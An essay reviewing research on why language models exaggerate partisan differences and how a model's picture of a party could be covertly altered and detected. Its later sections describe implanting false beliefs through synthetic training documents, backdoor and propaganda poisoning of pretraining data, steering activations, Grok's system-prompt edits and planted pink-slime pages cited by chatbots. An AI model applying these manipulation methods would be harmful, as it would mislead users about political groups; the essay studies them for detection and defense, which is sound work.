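Whether a model should reproduce a misperception depends on how the answer will be used. Suppose a researcher wants to test several messages that tell Democrats how few undemocratic actions Republicans would take, before paying for a survey. Her simulated Democrats have to start by overestimating that number, or there is nothing for the messages to correct. They also have to respond to the messages as people do. In the deliberation experiment, anyone who relied on GPT-5.1 would have expected balanced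 briefings to make partisans more hostile, and might have abandoned a program that works.

A chatbot's false belief about Republicans is an error whether the chatbot is telling a Democrat what Republicans would do or speaking for Republicans itself. If the Republican bot that Lira Luttges and colleagues built had copied Democrats' guesses about Republicans, it would have confirmed the mistakes in those guesses.

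A good model would therefore give the false belief when it plays a Democrat and the survey result when asked directly. None of these experiments shows whether a single model can do both. Kang's study, for example, used only simulated partisans. Testing this would only require asking one model the direct question and the role-play questions about the same actions.

Accurate simulations of misperceptions could also help people who want to exploit them. A campaign could test messages on simulated Democrats who already expect the worst of Republicans, and use the messages that alarm them most. Kang and colleagues warn against using their personas for disinformation or manipulation, but the method is already easy to use. In *Anamnesis*, Yu, Suh and colleagues (2026) turned it into an open-source website with 35,000 life stories, where people can run simulated surveys without programming. Several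 companies sell similar services.

Yu and colleagues state that their system does not replace studies with human participants. On a Pew survey about political types, its Wasserstein distance from the real answers (lower is closer) was 0.22 to 0.25, depending on how they matched stories to people, compared with 0.35 to 0.39 for simple prompts and 0.09 for the human benchmark. They did not test whether its simulated partisans hold realistic beliefs about each other, so a user who asks the site what Democrats think of Republicans has little basis for trusting the answer.

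Simulated answers may also end up in the training data of later models, and Wali and Tayyab worry that this would perpetuate the stereotypes in those answers. This could happen even if a simulated Democrat's description of Republicans exactly matched what Democrats believe, because a model trained on the description might learn it as a fact about Republicans.

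## Why models exaggerate party differences and what makes them more accurate

Language models could exaggerate the differences between Republicans and Democrats because of the text they learn from, the way developers train them afterward, or the way people question them. Training otherwise identical models on different text would be the decisive test, but it is expensive. However, each explanation predicts a particular pattern of errors, which researchers can compare with the errors models make.

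### Text written by outsiders

Much of what a model learns about Republicans comes from people who aren't Republicans. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson point out in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* that online text rarely states its author's identity. A woman who writes about school lunches, for example, seldom mentions that she is a woman. Text that does name a group is often about the group, and outsiders may write as much of it as members do.

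One experiment used answers from 3,200 people and four models, and covered 16 groups defined by race, gender, age and disability. For questions about topics such as immigration, it included 48 comparisons per group, using several measures of similarity. The models' answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations of the group than to members' own answers in 32 comparisons for non-binary people, 27 for people with impaired vision and 15 for White people. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, its answer focused on being unable to see the crowds at the border.

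The effect may be weaker for parties, which Wang and colleagues did not test. They expect it to be strongest for groups that outsiders mention more often than members do, but partisans often talk about their own party.

The results on moral values also count against the explanation that models simply absorbed outsiders' views. Outsiders' worst mistake about conservatives is thinking they care little about people who suffer. Models that had absorbed this view would make the same mistake, but the models Jeoung and colleagues tested estimated Republicans' concern for harm about right or slightly too high. However, developers train chat models not to insult people, which could hide a negative view of conservatives learned earlier in training. Testing a base model, which hasn't had this training, would show whether that explains the result.

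### Text written by the most vocal members

Republican politicians, activists and committed commenters probably write far more about politics than other Republicans do, and they tend to have stronger views. A model could therefore learn only from Republicans' own words and still be wrong about the average Republican's views.

This explanation fits the moral results better. In Graham and colleagues' website sample, strong conservatives rated the relevance of harm at 3.23 on average, compared with 3.43 for all conservatives. A model that treated strong conservatives as typical would have an exaggeration factor (γ) of 0.35 on this score, far below the 1.70 for people's guesses. On respect for authority, strong conservatives came close to the popular caricature. A model trained on text by vocal members should therefore exaggerate conservatives' respect for authority but mostly estimate their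 concern about harm correctly, as GPT-4 roughly did.

This explanation is less convincing on policy. GPT-3.5 placed Republicans at 6.9 on the seven-point health insurance scale, and vocal Republicans would have to choose 7 almost unanimously to average that. To test the explanation, researchers could survey the partisans who post most about politics and compare their average with the model's estimate. If the model's estimate were more extreme, something else would have to be contributing to the exaggeration.

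### Traits that set a group apart

People may also exaggerate because they give too much weight to whatever distinguishes a group. *Stereotypes* (Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues, 2016) measures how distinctive a trait is by dividing its frequency in one group by its frequency in another, a likelihood ratio like the one Ahler and Sood use.

To see how this could distort a party's average opinion, suppose that people choose between a government health plan (1), a mixed system (2) and private insurance (3):

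| | Government (1) | Mixed (2) | Private (3) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 35% | 50% | 15% | 1.8 |
| Republicans | 20% | 50% | 30% | 2.1 |
| Ratio of Republicans to Democrats | 0.57 | 1 | 2 | |
| Distorted picture of Republicans | 9.4% | 41.2% | 49.4% | 2.4 |

For the last row, we multiply each Republican percentage by its ratio and then rescale the results to add up to 100%. The most common Republican answer is actually the mixed system, but in the distorted percentages it is private insurance. The distorted Republican average is twice as far from the Democratic average as the true one is, so γ is 1.

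A model could learn this habit from people's writing, or by learning which words best predict that a text is about Republicans. Either way, the distortion starts from a real difference, which would explain why models usually get the direction right. But two results are hard to explain this way. On women's role in society, the parties' averages were only 0.27 points apart in the surveys, while Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 put them about three points apart, though part of the discrepancy may be because the surveys go back decades. Also, low concern for harm is more typical of conservatives than of liberals, so models should underrate conservatives' concern, as people do, but the models didn't.

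Jeoung and colleagues tested for overweighting with this equation:

estimate for Republicans = true average + ε × (P − 1)

Here P is the likelihood ratio for the two most distinctively Republican answers taken together. They found that ε was positive for most models and interpreted this as evidence of overweighting. But ε is the model's error divided by P − 1. Since P is greater than 1, ε is positive whenever a model places Republicans too far to the right, whatever the reason. A better test would take topics on which the parties are equally far apart and check whether the errors are larger where P is higher.

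There may also be a mistake in the published figures. For Republicans on the policy items, Llama 3 8B has an average ε of 0.59 with a standard deviation of 2.19, exactly the same as its figures for γ. Qwen2.5 72B's figures for ε and γ also match to within 0.01. Because ε and γ are calculated with different formulas, such close matches are unlikely.

### Later training

The training that turns a base model into a chat model tends to make its answers less varied, which could explain why simulated Republicans are so alike. Wang and colleagues instead trace this to pretraining. They argue that the score used there, cross-entropy, rewards a model for producing the most likely text and so erases minorities within a group.

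If 70% of the Republicans in the training text favor a policy and 30% oppose it, a model gets the best pretraining score by giving those answers probabilities of 70% and 30%. It would score much worse with 100% and 0%. Pretraining should therefore preserve disagreements that appear in the text. Comparisons by Kang's team suggest that it does, since base models kept more variety than chat models.

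Less variety in a model's answers also doesn't explain why its averages exaggerate party differences. If a model always gave the most common Republican answer, it would make Republicans look too extreme on some questions and too moderate on others.

European evidence suggests that later training hardly changes which parties' language a model predicts well. Lerner and Yvon measured how well base models and their chat versions predicted each party's speeches in the European Parliament, and found a correlation of 0.99 between the two. On Portuguese manifestos, the base version of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, needed an average of 128 bits to encode a passage by the Socialist Party and 155 for one by the far-right party Chega. The chat version needed 172 and 201. Later training made both parties' passages harder to predict, but the difference between them only grew from 27 to 29 bits.

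These figures describe politicians' language, not voters' values. For American parties, researchers could ask the base and chat versions of the same model what percentage of Republicans hold a given view. If both versions exaggerated equally, the chat version's additional training would not be the cause.

### Naming the party in the question

The word "Republican" suggests a contrast with "Democrat", so a question that names a party may lead a model to describe how the parties differ instead of what the group is like. Two earlier results fit this idea. Simulated social media users described their opponents less harshly once researchers deleted the sentence naming the user's party, and models simulated partisans more realistically from long life stories than from short lists of characteristics. But both changes also altered the other information the model was given about the person.

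Wang and colleagues changed only the label, replacing descriptions such as "Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre. For Black men and women, this often made the models' answers more like those of real members of the group, though some differences remained. This wouldn't work for parties, because few names reveal how someone votes. A better test would be to ask models about Republicans alone, about Republicans and Democrats together, and about Republicans and the general public. If contrast causes the exaggeration, their estimate for Republicans should be most extreme when the question mentions Democrats.

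Naming a group can also affect which subjects a model brings up. *Directionality and representativeness are differentiable components of stereotypes in large language models* (Nicolas and Caliskan, 2024) distinguishes how highly a stereotype rates a group on a trait from how much of the stereotype is about that trait. For example, Americans rate nurses and doctors as similarly warm and competent, but when asked to list characteristics freely, they mostly mention warmth for nurses and competence for doctors. In ChatGPT's descriptions of many social groups, a group's warmth rating explained only about 5% of the variation in how much of its description was about warmth. The equivalent figure for competence was about 6%.

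A chatbot could make the same kind of error about political parties, although Nicolas and Caliskan did not study them. It might describe Republicans only in terms of tradition and order, and Democrats only in terms of compassion. Every sentence could be true, but a reader would probably conclude that Republicans care little about compassion. A questionnaire can't detect this omission, because it makes the model rate every value.

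### Finding politics and morality inside a model

If exaggeration came from a distorted internal representation, researchers might be able to find it there. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, looked for a liberal-to-conservative scale inside three small open models. They prompted each model to write a statement by each of 552 American politicians, nearly all of them members of the 2019–2021 Congress. As it did so, they recorded the activity of its attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. For each head, they fitted a formula to predict the politician's ideology score:

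predicted score = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θₙxₙ

The x values are the head's outputs, and the θ values are weights. The true scores, called DW-NOMINATE, come from voting records and run from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

Kim and colleagues tested each formula on politicians they hadn't used to fit it. In each model, the best head's predictions had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the true scores. More complicated formulas did about as well. When they averaged the predictions from the 32 best heads in Llama 2, the formulas also ranked news outlets by political slant, with a correlation of 0.80.

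A correlation of 0.85 is less impressive than it sounds, because the two parties in Congress barely overlap on this scale. Suppose that a formula separated the parties perfectly but put the members of each in random order. If the parties were equally large, its rank correlation would still be 0.75. In general, it would be

0.75 + 0.25r

where r is the rank correlation within each party. So 0.85 corresponds to an r of only about 0.4. The models seem to contain a lot of information about who belongs to which party, and less about who is moderate or extreme.

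The method also can't detect exaggeration. If a model represented every politician as twice as far from the center as they are, their order would stay the same, and so would the rank correlation. Fitting the formula to the true scores would also shrink the distances back to the right size. A model could therefore have a clear internal scale from left to right and still put both parties in the wrong places on it. Politicians' voting records are also weak evidence of what their voters value.

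Tam's probe, which predicts a politician's party from a tweet, has similar limits, but it suggests that a model can contain information that doesn't appear in its answers. Given one Republican and one Democratic tweet, the probe scores the Republican one higher 94.5% of the time. When Tam asked the model directly, its answers were correct for 64.4% of tweets. These percentages aren't comparable because the first is for pairs of tweets and the second is for single tweets. But from the distance between the probe's scores for Republican and Democratic tweets (d = 1.94), we can estimate that it would classify about 83% of single tweets correctly, which is still much better than the model's own answers. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar probe on the same family of models that reached 90% accuracy.

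Removing this internal direction doesn't reliably make a model neutral. When Tam deleted it while the model was writing, a description of Bernie Sanders became bland and factual, but the model still wrote that Medicare for All would "be a step back for patient care and physician autonomy". Tam suggests that partisanship may occupy several directions, or that later layers may restore it. Hu, Yang and colleagues similarly warn in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* that a single political axis can mix up different concepts.

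Models also represent moral concerns as directions in their internal activations. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied 14 base and chat models. For each moral foundation, they averaged a model's activations over short scenarios about it and subtracted the average for other scenarios. They checked these directions against Reddit posts that people had labeled by foundation, and found that the models distinguished the foundations much as people do. This structure emerged in pretraining, and later training changed parts of it.

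A direction for loyalty shows that a model can recognize when a text is about loyalty, but not how much loyalty the model attributes to Republicans. To find that out, a researcher would have to measure descriptions of Republicans along the direction and convert the result into a questionnaire score, using descriptions of groups whose scores are already known.

Kozlowski and colleagues come closer to this by telling models to take a liberal or conservative viewpoint and measuring 10,000 common words along 33 scales. The viewpoint changed how the words related to each other, and consistent patterns formed about halfway through the models' layers. They compared these patterns with older word models of political language. This comparison can show whether a model associates words as partisans do, but not whether it accurately represents what partisans tell survey researchers.

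### Prompts that warn against stereotypes

People who learn that they are relying on a mental shortcut can sometimes correct for it, so Jeoung and colleagues tried the same with models. They used three prompts:

- **Warning.** The prompt explained that people overestimate how common a group's distinctive traits are, and told the model to answer with this in mind.
- **Reasons.** The prompt added "Please give reasons for your answer."
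- **Feedback.** The model saw its first answer and the explanation from the warning, and then gave a revised answer.

A number called κ (kappa) measures the effect. It is the model's likelihood ratio for the answer that most distinguishes Republicans from Democrats in its replies, divided by the share of Republicans who really chose that answer. Suppose that 20% of Republicans choose 7 on a scale, but a model estimates that 60% of Republicans and 4% of Democrats do. The model's likelihood ratio is 60 / 4 = 15, and κ is 15 / 0.2 = 75.

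κ can be too low, although Jeoung and colleagues treat a lower κ as better. A model with exactly the right percentages would have a ratio of 4 and a κ of 20. A model that estimated the percentages as 20% and 10% would have a κ of 10 but would understate the difference. The best κ is therefore roughly the value calculated from the survey answers, which appears in the last row of each table.

For the policy questions:

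| Model | No extra prompt | Warning | Reasons | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 83.34 | 22.17 | 22.25 | 42.62 |
| GPT-3.5 | 68.99 | 21.66 | 19.21 | 40.90 |
| GPT-4 | 114.72 | 26.65 | 32.70 | 25.37 |
| Gemini Pro | 45.06 | 26.89 | 23.41 | 14.15 |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.84 | 16.89 | 8.53 | 12.37 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 10.98 | 10.19 | 9.90 | 10.34 |
| Survey answers | 17.76 | | | |

For the moral questionnaire:

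| Model | No extra prompt | Warning | Reasons | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 191.55 | 57.27 | 67.03 | 39.89 |
| GPT-3.5 | 71.73 | 29.42 | 36.50 | 53.21 |
| GPT-4 | 157.41 | 47.90 | 48.89 | 18.48 |
| Gemini Pro | 58.64 | 43.40 | 51.46 | 30.73 |
| Llama 3 8B | 19.46 | 13.58 | 21.22 | 21.05 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 19.52 | 20.52 | 20.51 | 10.00 |
| Survey answers | 23.26 | | | |

For the first four models, every prompt brought κ closer to the survey's value on both sets of questions. The other two started below the survey's value, so lowering κ further would make them less accurate. All three prompts made Qwen2.5 slightly less accurate on policy, and feedback cut its κ on moral values to less than half the survey's. The warning improved Llama 3 on policy by raising its κ from 10.84 to 16.89, almost exactly the survey's value.

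On the same policy questions, these two models had average γ values of 0.59 and 0.76, which means that they exaggerated Republicans' positions. Their κ values therefore don't show that they understate the parties' differences. The two measures disagree because κ depends on one answer option, while γ depends on the average of all of them.

κ also depends on how varied a model's replies are. If a model gives the same reply all 20 times for each party, it never gives the Republican answer for Democrats, and calculating the ratio means dividing by zero. Researchers can avoid this by adding a small number, but the size of κ then depends on the number they add. Llama 2's replies hardly varied, so its fall from 83 to 22 might mean only that the warning made them more varied, and not that they became more accurate on average.

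Even if the improvement is real, a model might simply be moving every answer toward the middle of the scale, since the warning contains no facts about either party. This would reduce exaggerated differences but make other answers less accurate. Llama 2, for example, gave both parties a 4 on the rights of people accused of crimes, although their voters differ by about half a point. If the warning led Llama 2 to use better information, its answers for the two parties should move apart on that question.

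### Using survey data

Developers can train a model on survey results, which contain facts about the parties. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions of Public Opinions*, Suh and colleagues (2025) collected 3,362 questions with the answers of many groups of Americans, and trained models to predict what percentage of each group would choose each option. This reduced the distance between the models' predictions and the real answers by up to 46% compared with other methods, and also improved predictions for surveys and groups that were not in the training data.

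That last result matters most, because a model that had only memorized the answers would do no better on new questions. But the 46% refers to the match with whole distributions, which can improve even if the predicted gap between the parties doesn't shrink. Measuring the effect on exaggeration would also require comparing γ before and after training. Knowledge learned from surveys also becomes outdated as the parties change.

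Letting a model look up recent surveys is an easier way to keep it current. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's rules for how its models should behave, includes a similar case in which a user asks for average SAT scores by ethnicity and parents' education. In the approved response, the model searches the web and reports the figures with their source. Refusing to answer counts as a violation. A chatbot could answer a question about Republicans' values the same way, by giving percentages, the survey's date and the wording of its question.

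Web search did not consistently make models more accurate when Parikh's team asked them to predict how voters would rate presidential candidates. A model may find commentary instead of a survey, find a survey of politicians instead of voters, or report only the questions on which the parties differ most. If no survey covers a question, the model still has to rely on its general picture of the party.

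### Developers' tests of political bias

AI companies test their models for political bias, but mostly in ways that would miss exaggeration. Under OpenAI's rules, a model should make the best case for every position and give each one space according to how widely people accept it and how good its evidence is. This works for questions such as whether to raise taxes on the wealthy. For factual questions, such as what Republicans think about those taxes, the model should rely on sound evidence instead.

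In October 2025, OpenAI published a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded from different political angles. It checks answers for five problems, including presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and dismissing the user's view. A month later, Anthropic published a test that gives a model pairs of requests from opposing sides, such as one to argue for a Republican policy and one to argue for the Democratic alternative. Another model then judges whether the two replies are equally helpful and thorough. Claude Opus 4.1 was even-handed on 95% of the 1,350 pairs, GPT-5 on 89% and Llama 4 on 66%.

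Both tests are useful for finding favoritism, but they can miss exaggeration that affects both parties equally. Suppose a model places Republicans one point too far to the right on every issue and Democrats one point too far to the left. It could get a perfect score for even-handedness while doubling a real gap of two points. To catch this, a company would have to compare the model's statements about each party with surveys of that party's voters.

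### Accurate answers and acceptable answers

Rules against stereotyping don't guarantee accuracy either, because models don't always follow their developers' rules. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman et al., 2025) tested 16 models against rules published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. When a model from the same company judged the answers, Anthropic's models followed their company's rules 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%.

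*SpecEval* illustrates a rule against attacking people's identity with an answer to a question about why conservatives and liberals disagree. The rule comes from Sparrow, a chatbot that Google's DeepMind presented in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022). Google had published only the rules, so Ahmed and colleagues added the good and bad examples. The models that judged the answers saw these examples, so this answer is part of the grading standard, not a result from one of the tested models.

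Examples like these teach a judge more about tone than accuracy. In the examples for a separate rule against stereotypes, the bad answer says that Japanese people are always indirect in business meetings and that Americans are loud and aggressive. The good answer says that Japanese meetings often emphasize hierarchy and consensus, while American ones are often more direct. The good answer is more polite and cautious, but it makes a similar contrast, and neither answer cites data.

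Whether American conservatives put order ahead of compassion depends on the question. When Graham and colleagues asked conservatives which considerations matter to right and wrong, they rated harm highest and authority fourth. When conservatives were asked whether they agreed or disagreed with a set of statements, authority came first and harm fourth. A model might say that conservatives tend to value tradition and order, while liberals tend to value compassion and fairness. This could seem acceptable because it is polite and describes real differences, but it would hide how conservatives' ratings vary with the question.

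Asking conservatives whether they approve of the answer might not reveal the problem, because they underestimate how much other conservatives care about harm. They could also reject an accurate answer. Democracy Fund found that Republicans support democratic norms much less consistently than Democrats do, and many Republicans would probably consider a chatbot biased for saying so.

Party members' reactions to a description are still worth collecting, because a survey can't show whether they would accept its wording. A chatbot could correctly report how many Republicans oppose abortion and then give a reason that hardly any of them would recognize as their own. Researchers could ask Republican reviewers whether the description fits them personally, rather than Republicans in general, because people know their own values better than their party's.

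## How a model's picture of a party could be changed covertly, and how a change could be found

Someone could use the methods that can make a model's picture of Republicans more accurate, such as training it on chosen documents, to deliberately make that picture less accurate. Such a change would be hard to notice because no single sentence would have to be false. Suppose a company reduces the share of its chatbot's descriptions of Republicans that mention compassion from 60% to 40%. A tester would need about 97 descriptions from before the change and 97 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, and few users will ever ask for that many.

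*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies slants of this kind, which it describes as "only detectable in aggregate". It lists 38 techniques, such as adding caveats to one side's arguments but not the other's. Even word order can change the impression a sentence leaves without changing the facts. A sentence about a politician's speech leaves a better impression if it ends with the applause than with the speech's controversial claims.

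To measure political slant, Phan and colleagues gave models the same request about paired subjects, such as socialism and capitalism or Obama and Reagan, and had another model judge whether the two replies used different rhetoric. A score of 100% would mean the judge found no bias in any pair. GPT-5.5 scored 38%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 41% and Grok 4.1 Fast 47%. They call this covert political bias, but the scores don't show that anyone intended it. The pairs also concern ideas and public figures, not what ordinary partisans value.

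Users may find a slanted answer plausible because they already share the stereotype. Graham and colleagues' participants underestimated conservatives' rating of the relevance of harm by about a point, so a model altered to underestimate it by half a point would still seem more favorable to conservatives than the average guess. The company responsible could also blame ordinary error, since models exaggerate party differences even when nobody intends them to.

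### Training by the developer

Developers have the most control over a model's picture of a party because they choose its training data. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how firmly training can implant a false belief. They had AI write thousands of documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that presented a false claim as true, and then trained Llama 3.3 70B on them. They did this separately for 24 claims, which ranged from plausible recent events to a wrong law of gravity.

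One false claim was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers checked whether the model would use the claim in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. They also told the model that its training had included something false and to answer from common sense. In another test, a second model argued against the claim over four turns. Most of the beliefs survived, though the most absurd ones were fragile. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a reasoning model, giving it more time to think made almost no difference.

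The implanted beliefs could also be hard to find inside the model. An ordinary probe trained to separate true statements from false ones mostly classified the implanted false claims as true. A stricter probe, trained on a smaller model implanted with both true and false claims, detected most of the false ones. But among the most plausible claims, it missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

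An exaggerated picture of Republicans would probably be closer to the plausible claims than to the wrong law of gravity, since much of what a model has read already supports it. That suggests it would be easy to implant and hard to detect. But Slocum and colleagues tested isolated facts, and they note that larger systems of connected beliefs may behave differently. What a model has learned about Republicans is connected to thousands of other things it has learned about American politics. If someone changed the model's estimate of Republicans' average concern about harm, those other beliefs might not all change to match, and the resulting contradictions could reveal the change.

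Training could also make later changes easier. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a single training run that teaches a model to treat whatever appears in a labeled part of its prompt as established fact. The method worked nearly as well as training on each fact separately on some tests and fell short on others, but it improved with more training examples. If it became reliable, whoever wrote the prompt could replace a model's beliefs about a party without retraining the model. The researchers see it as a way to build test models for audits.

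Changing a model's political behavior doesn't take much data. Phan's team trained Qwen3-14B, a small open model, on about 1,000 prompts to make it treat the two sides alike. Its score for balanced rhetoric rose from 21% to 62%, and its score for giving direct, substantive help rose from 52% to 95%. Both final scores were higher than those of any commercial model the team tested. The model also came to value the lives of people with different political orientations more equally, according to a test that infers these values from the trade-offs a model makes, although the training hadn't targeted this.

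The experiment aimed to remove bias, but it also shows that training a model to be neutral depends heavily on how balance is defined. For part of the training, another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote one left-leaning and one right-leaning answer on each topic, and answers midway between them received the highest reward. If one side's example were a caricature, the midpoint would shift. A developer could therefore slant a model, by accident or on purpose, while training it to be neutral.

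Anyone who can run a model on their own computers can alter its internal activity while it writes. Tam did this with Llama 3.1 8B, using the direction in that activity that separates Republican tweets from Democratic ones. Across 150 prompts on contested issues, pushing the activity along this direction changed the model's positions, its tone and the sources it named. When pushed to the left, the model wrote that raising the minimum wage to $15 would benefit workers in the long term, but when pushed to the right, it wrote that the increase would cost the average family about $1,200 a year.

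This method was too crude for a covert change. The model opposed repealing Obamacare whichever way Tam pushed it. It also invented quotations and attributed them to real people, including Mo Brooks, a Republican congressman, and readers could check those quotations. The direction comes from politicians' tweets, and nobody has shown that pushing the model along it changes the model's estimate of what a party's voters value.

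### Instructions from the company that runs the chatbot

A system prompt is easier to change than a model's training, and the change takes effect at once. The best-documented cases involve Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI that answers users' questions on his social network, X.

In February 2025, users discovered that a change to Grok's system prompt was stopping it from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, xAI blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI. On 14 May, somebody changed the prompt again, and Grok began posting about "white genocide" in South Africa, often in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said this change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and violated company policy, according to IT-Online.

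xAI already had a procedure for reviewing such changes, but whoever made this one got around it, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The company promised stricter checks, a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock, and public access to Grok's system prompts.

Other changes that year came from the company's leadership. When Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilization, Musk said he would "fix that by morning", according to Here & Now (2025), an American radio program. Grok's answer changed to low fertility rates, which Musk often warns about. Fortune (2025) reported that in July, after another change to the prompt, Grok told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental".

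The New York Times tested how much the prompts mattered. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, reporters ran Grok with the system prompts xAI had used at different times and asked it 41 political questions written by NORC, a survey organization at the University of Chicago. By 11 July, answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, mostly on the government and the economy. But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to FlowingData (2025). heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"* also reports a temporary exception to the rightward trend in July, just after Grok published antisemitic posts.

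The Times results show that a few sentences in a prompt can change many political answers, but not always in the intended direction. The results are mostly about Grok's own opinions. The analysis also covered whether the left or the right is more violent, which is closer to a belief about partisans but isn't about what either side's ordinary members value. Grok's comment about electing Democrats was about the party's policies.

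Only the February and May changes clearly count as attempts to hide something from users, since Musk publicly announced his intentions for the others. Both were easy to notice. In May, for example, Grok brought up South Africa in unrelated conversations. If the new instruction had been to mention tradition a little more often when describing Republicans, users would have seen nothing odd to report. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues cite the Grok episode as a reason to worry that subtler failures are already affecting people unnoticed.

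Many other companies build chatbots on models they didn't train, and they can control these models through their own system prompts, though less firmly than a developer can through training. When Slocum and colleagues put false claims in a system prompt instead of training the model on them, the model used the claims in related tasks but often abandoned them when challenged. Asking such a chatbot for survey evidence might therefore get a user a less slanted answer, but she would only ask if she already had a reason to doubt the first one.

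### Text planted for training

People with no access to a model can still publish text that it might be trained on. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 250 malicious documents were enough to implant a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The attack worked equally well in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest were trained on over 20 times more ordinary text than the smallest.

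Planting a backdoor is much easier than changing a model's picture of Republicans, so even if 250 web pages are enough for a backdoor, they may not be enough to change that picture. If a backdoor's trigger appears only in the planted documents, nothing else in the training text contradicts what the model learns about it from them. A planted description of Republicans would have to compete with an enormous number of other descriptions.

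In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) come closer to the relevant case because they tried to change preferences. They added short texts that favored one brand over another, such as Boeing over Airbus, to the pretraining data of small models, then trained the models to chat using clean data. The table shows how often their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the brand the texts favored, averaged over three pairs of companies.

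| Planted text as a share of training data | After pretraining | After chat training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.01% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 0.1% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

The planted text clearly changed the base model, but nearly all of the effect disappeared in chat training. With 20 test questions for each pair of brands, the remaining differences of two or three points could easily be chance. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the effect at the highest dose, while the largest kept 14%. If this trend continued, commercial chatbots would keep very little, but this is only a guess because they are much larger than these models and their later training is very different.

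Even the lowest dose, 0.001%, was much more than 250 documents. The largest model was trained on about 52 billion tokens, so that dose was around half a million tokens, or roughly 10,000 short comments.

The same researchers estimated whether comments posted on ordinary websites would reach a model's training data at all. They multiplied three probabilities:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

About 3.4% of the web pages that Graf and colleagues sampled had comments. In a simulation, 71.9% of the comments they inserted survived the page's conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters for language and quality. Together, these rates imply that inserted comments would reach the training data from about 0.13% of pages. They point out that this exceeds Wikipedia's share of the documents in one large training set, which is 0.067%. But the comparison assumes that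 someone tries to post on every page in the collection. The researchers also didn't post on real websites, where defenses against automated comments could lower the figure. Advertisements wouldn't work, because their content doesn't appear in the text that developers collect.

Developers could reduce the risk by removing comments before training, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post anonymously, or comparing copies of a page collected at different times. These defenses would work less well against political stereotypes than against brand advertising. Sincere users also post exaggerated descriptions of Republicans and Democrats, so a filter can't separate them from a campaign's posts by content alone.

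### Text planted for search

Chatbots that search the web can repeat a planted page the day it appears, without being retrained. In September 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, published an audit of "pink slime" sites, partisan websites that pose as independent local news. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes the results from a Politico article by two NewsGuard analysts. The analysts chose six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites and asked seven chatbots questions about candidates and issues those sites had recently covered.

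| Chatbot | Answers citing a pink slime site |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70.8% |
| Copilot | 54.2% |
| Perplexity | 54.2% |
| Claude | 50.0% |
| Gemini | 41.7% |
| Meta AI | 37.5% |
| Grok | 29.2% |
| All seven | 48.2% |

Only one of the 168 answers mentioned that the source was partisan. In 7.7% of them, a pink slime site was the only source cited in the text.

The questions came from the sites' own coverage, which made these pages unusually relevant, so the 48.2% figure does not apply to election answers in general. With 24 questions per chatbot, the differences between chatbots in the middle of the table could also be chance. A chatbot can also cite a partisan page for something true.

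The chatbots cited left-leaning sites in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning sites in 11.9%. The analysts think this may be because the left-leaning sites publish far more often, not because the chatbots favor them. If so, a group could influence answers about its opponents just by publishing more, and testing only the model for bias would not reveal the cause.

False stories have reached chatbots in the same way. Lawfare describes NewsGuard's first audit, from July 2024, in which ten leading models repeated stories linked to a Russian influence operation 31.75% of the time. The operation used invented local newspapers such as the "Boston Times".

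More recent evidence is less worrying. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (NPR, 2026) compared chatbots with search engines and found that the chatbots failed less often. The comparison is rough, because a chatbot failed if it repeated a false story or accepted a false premise, while a search engine failed if the relevant links on its first page offered only false information. Chatbots and search engines pointed to state-controlled and state-aligned media at similar rates. Planting pages for chatbots may therefore be no more effective than planting them for search engines, which propagandists have done for years.

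These audits all covered news stories, candidates and issues. For partisan values, the equivalent would be a site that reported only the most alarming survey results about the other party's voters. Each article could be accurate, so checking the claims one by one would not expose the pattern. Researchers could instead ask chatbots what each party's voters value, with web search on and off, and compare both sets of answers with surveys.

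### Surveying each version of a model

Nobody has publicly documented a covert change to a model's description of what ordinary partisans value. This is only weak evidence that none has happened, because the political changes people noticed were much cruder, and companies don't routinely publish the measurements that would reveal a subtle one.

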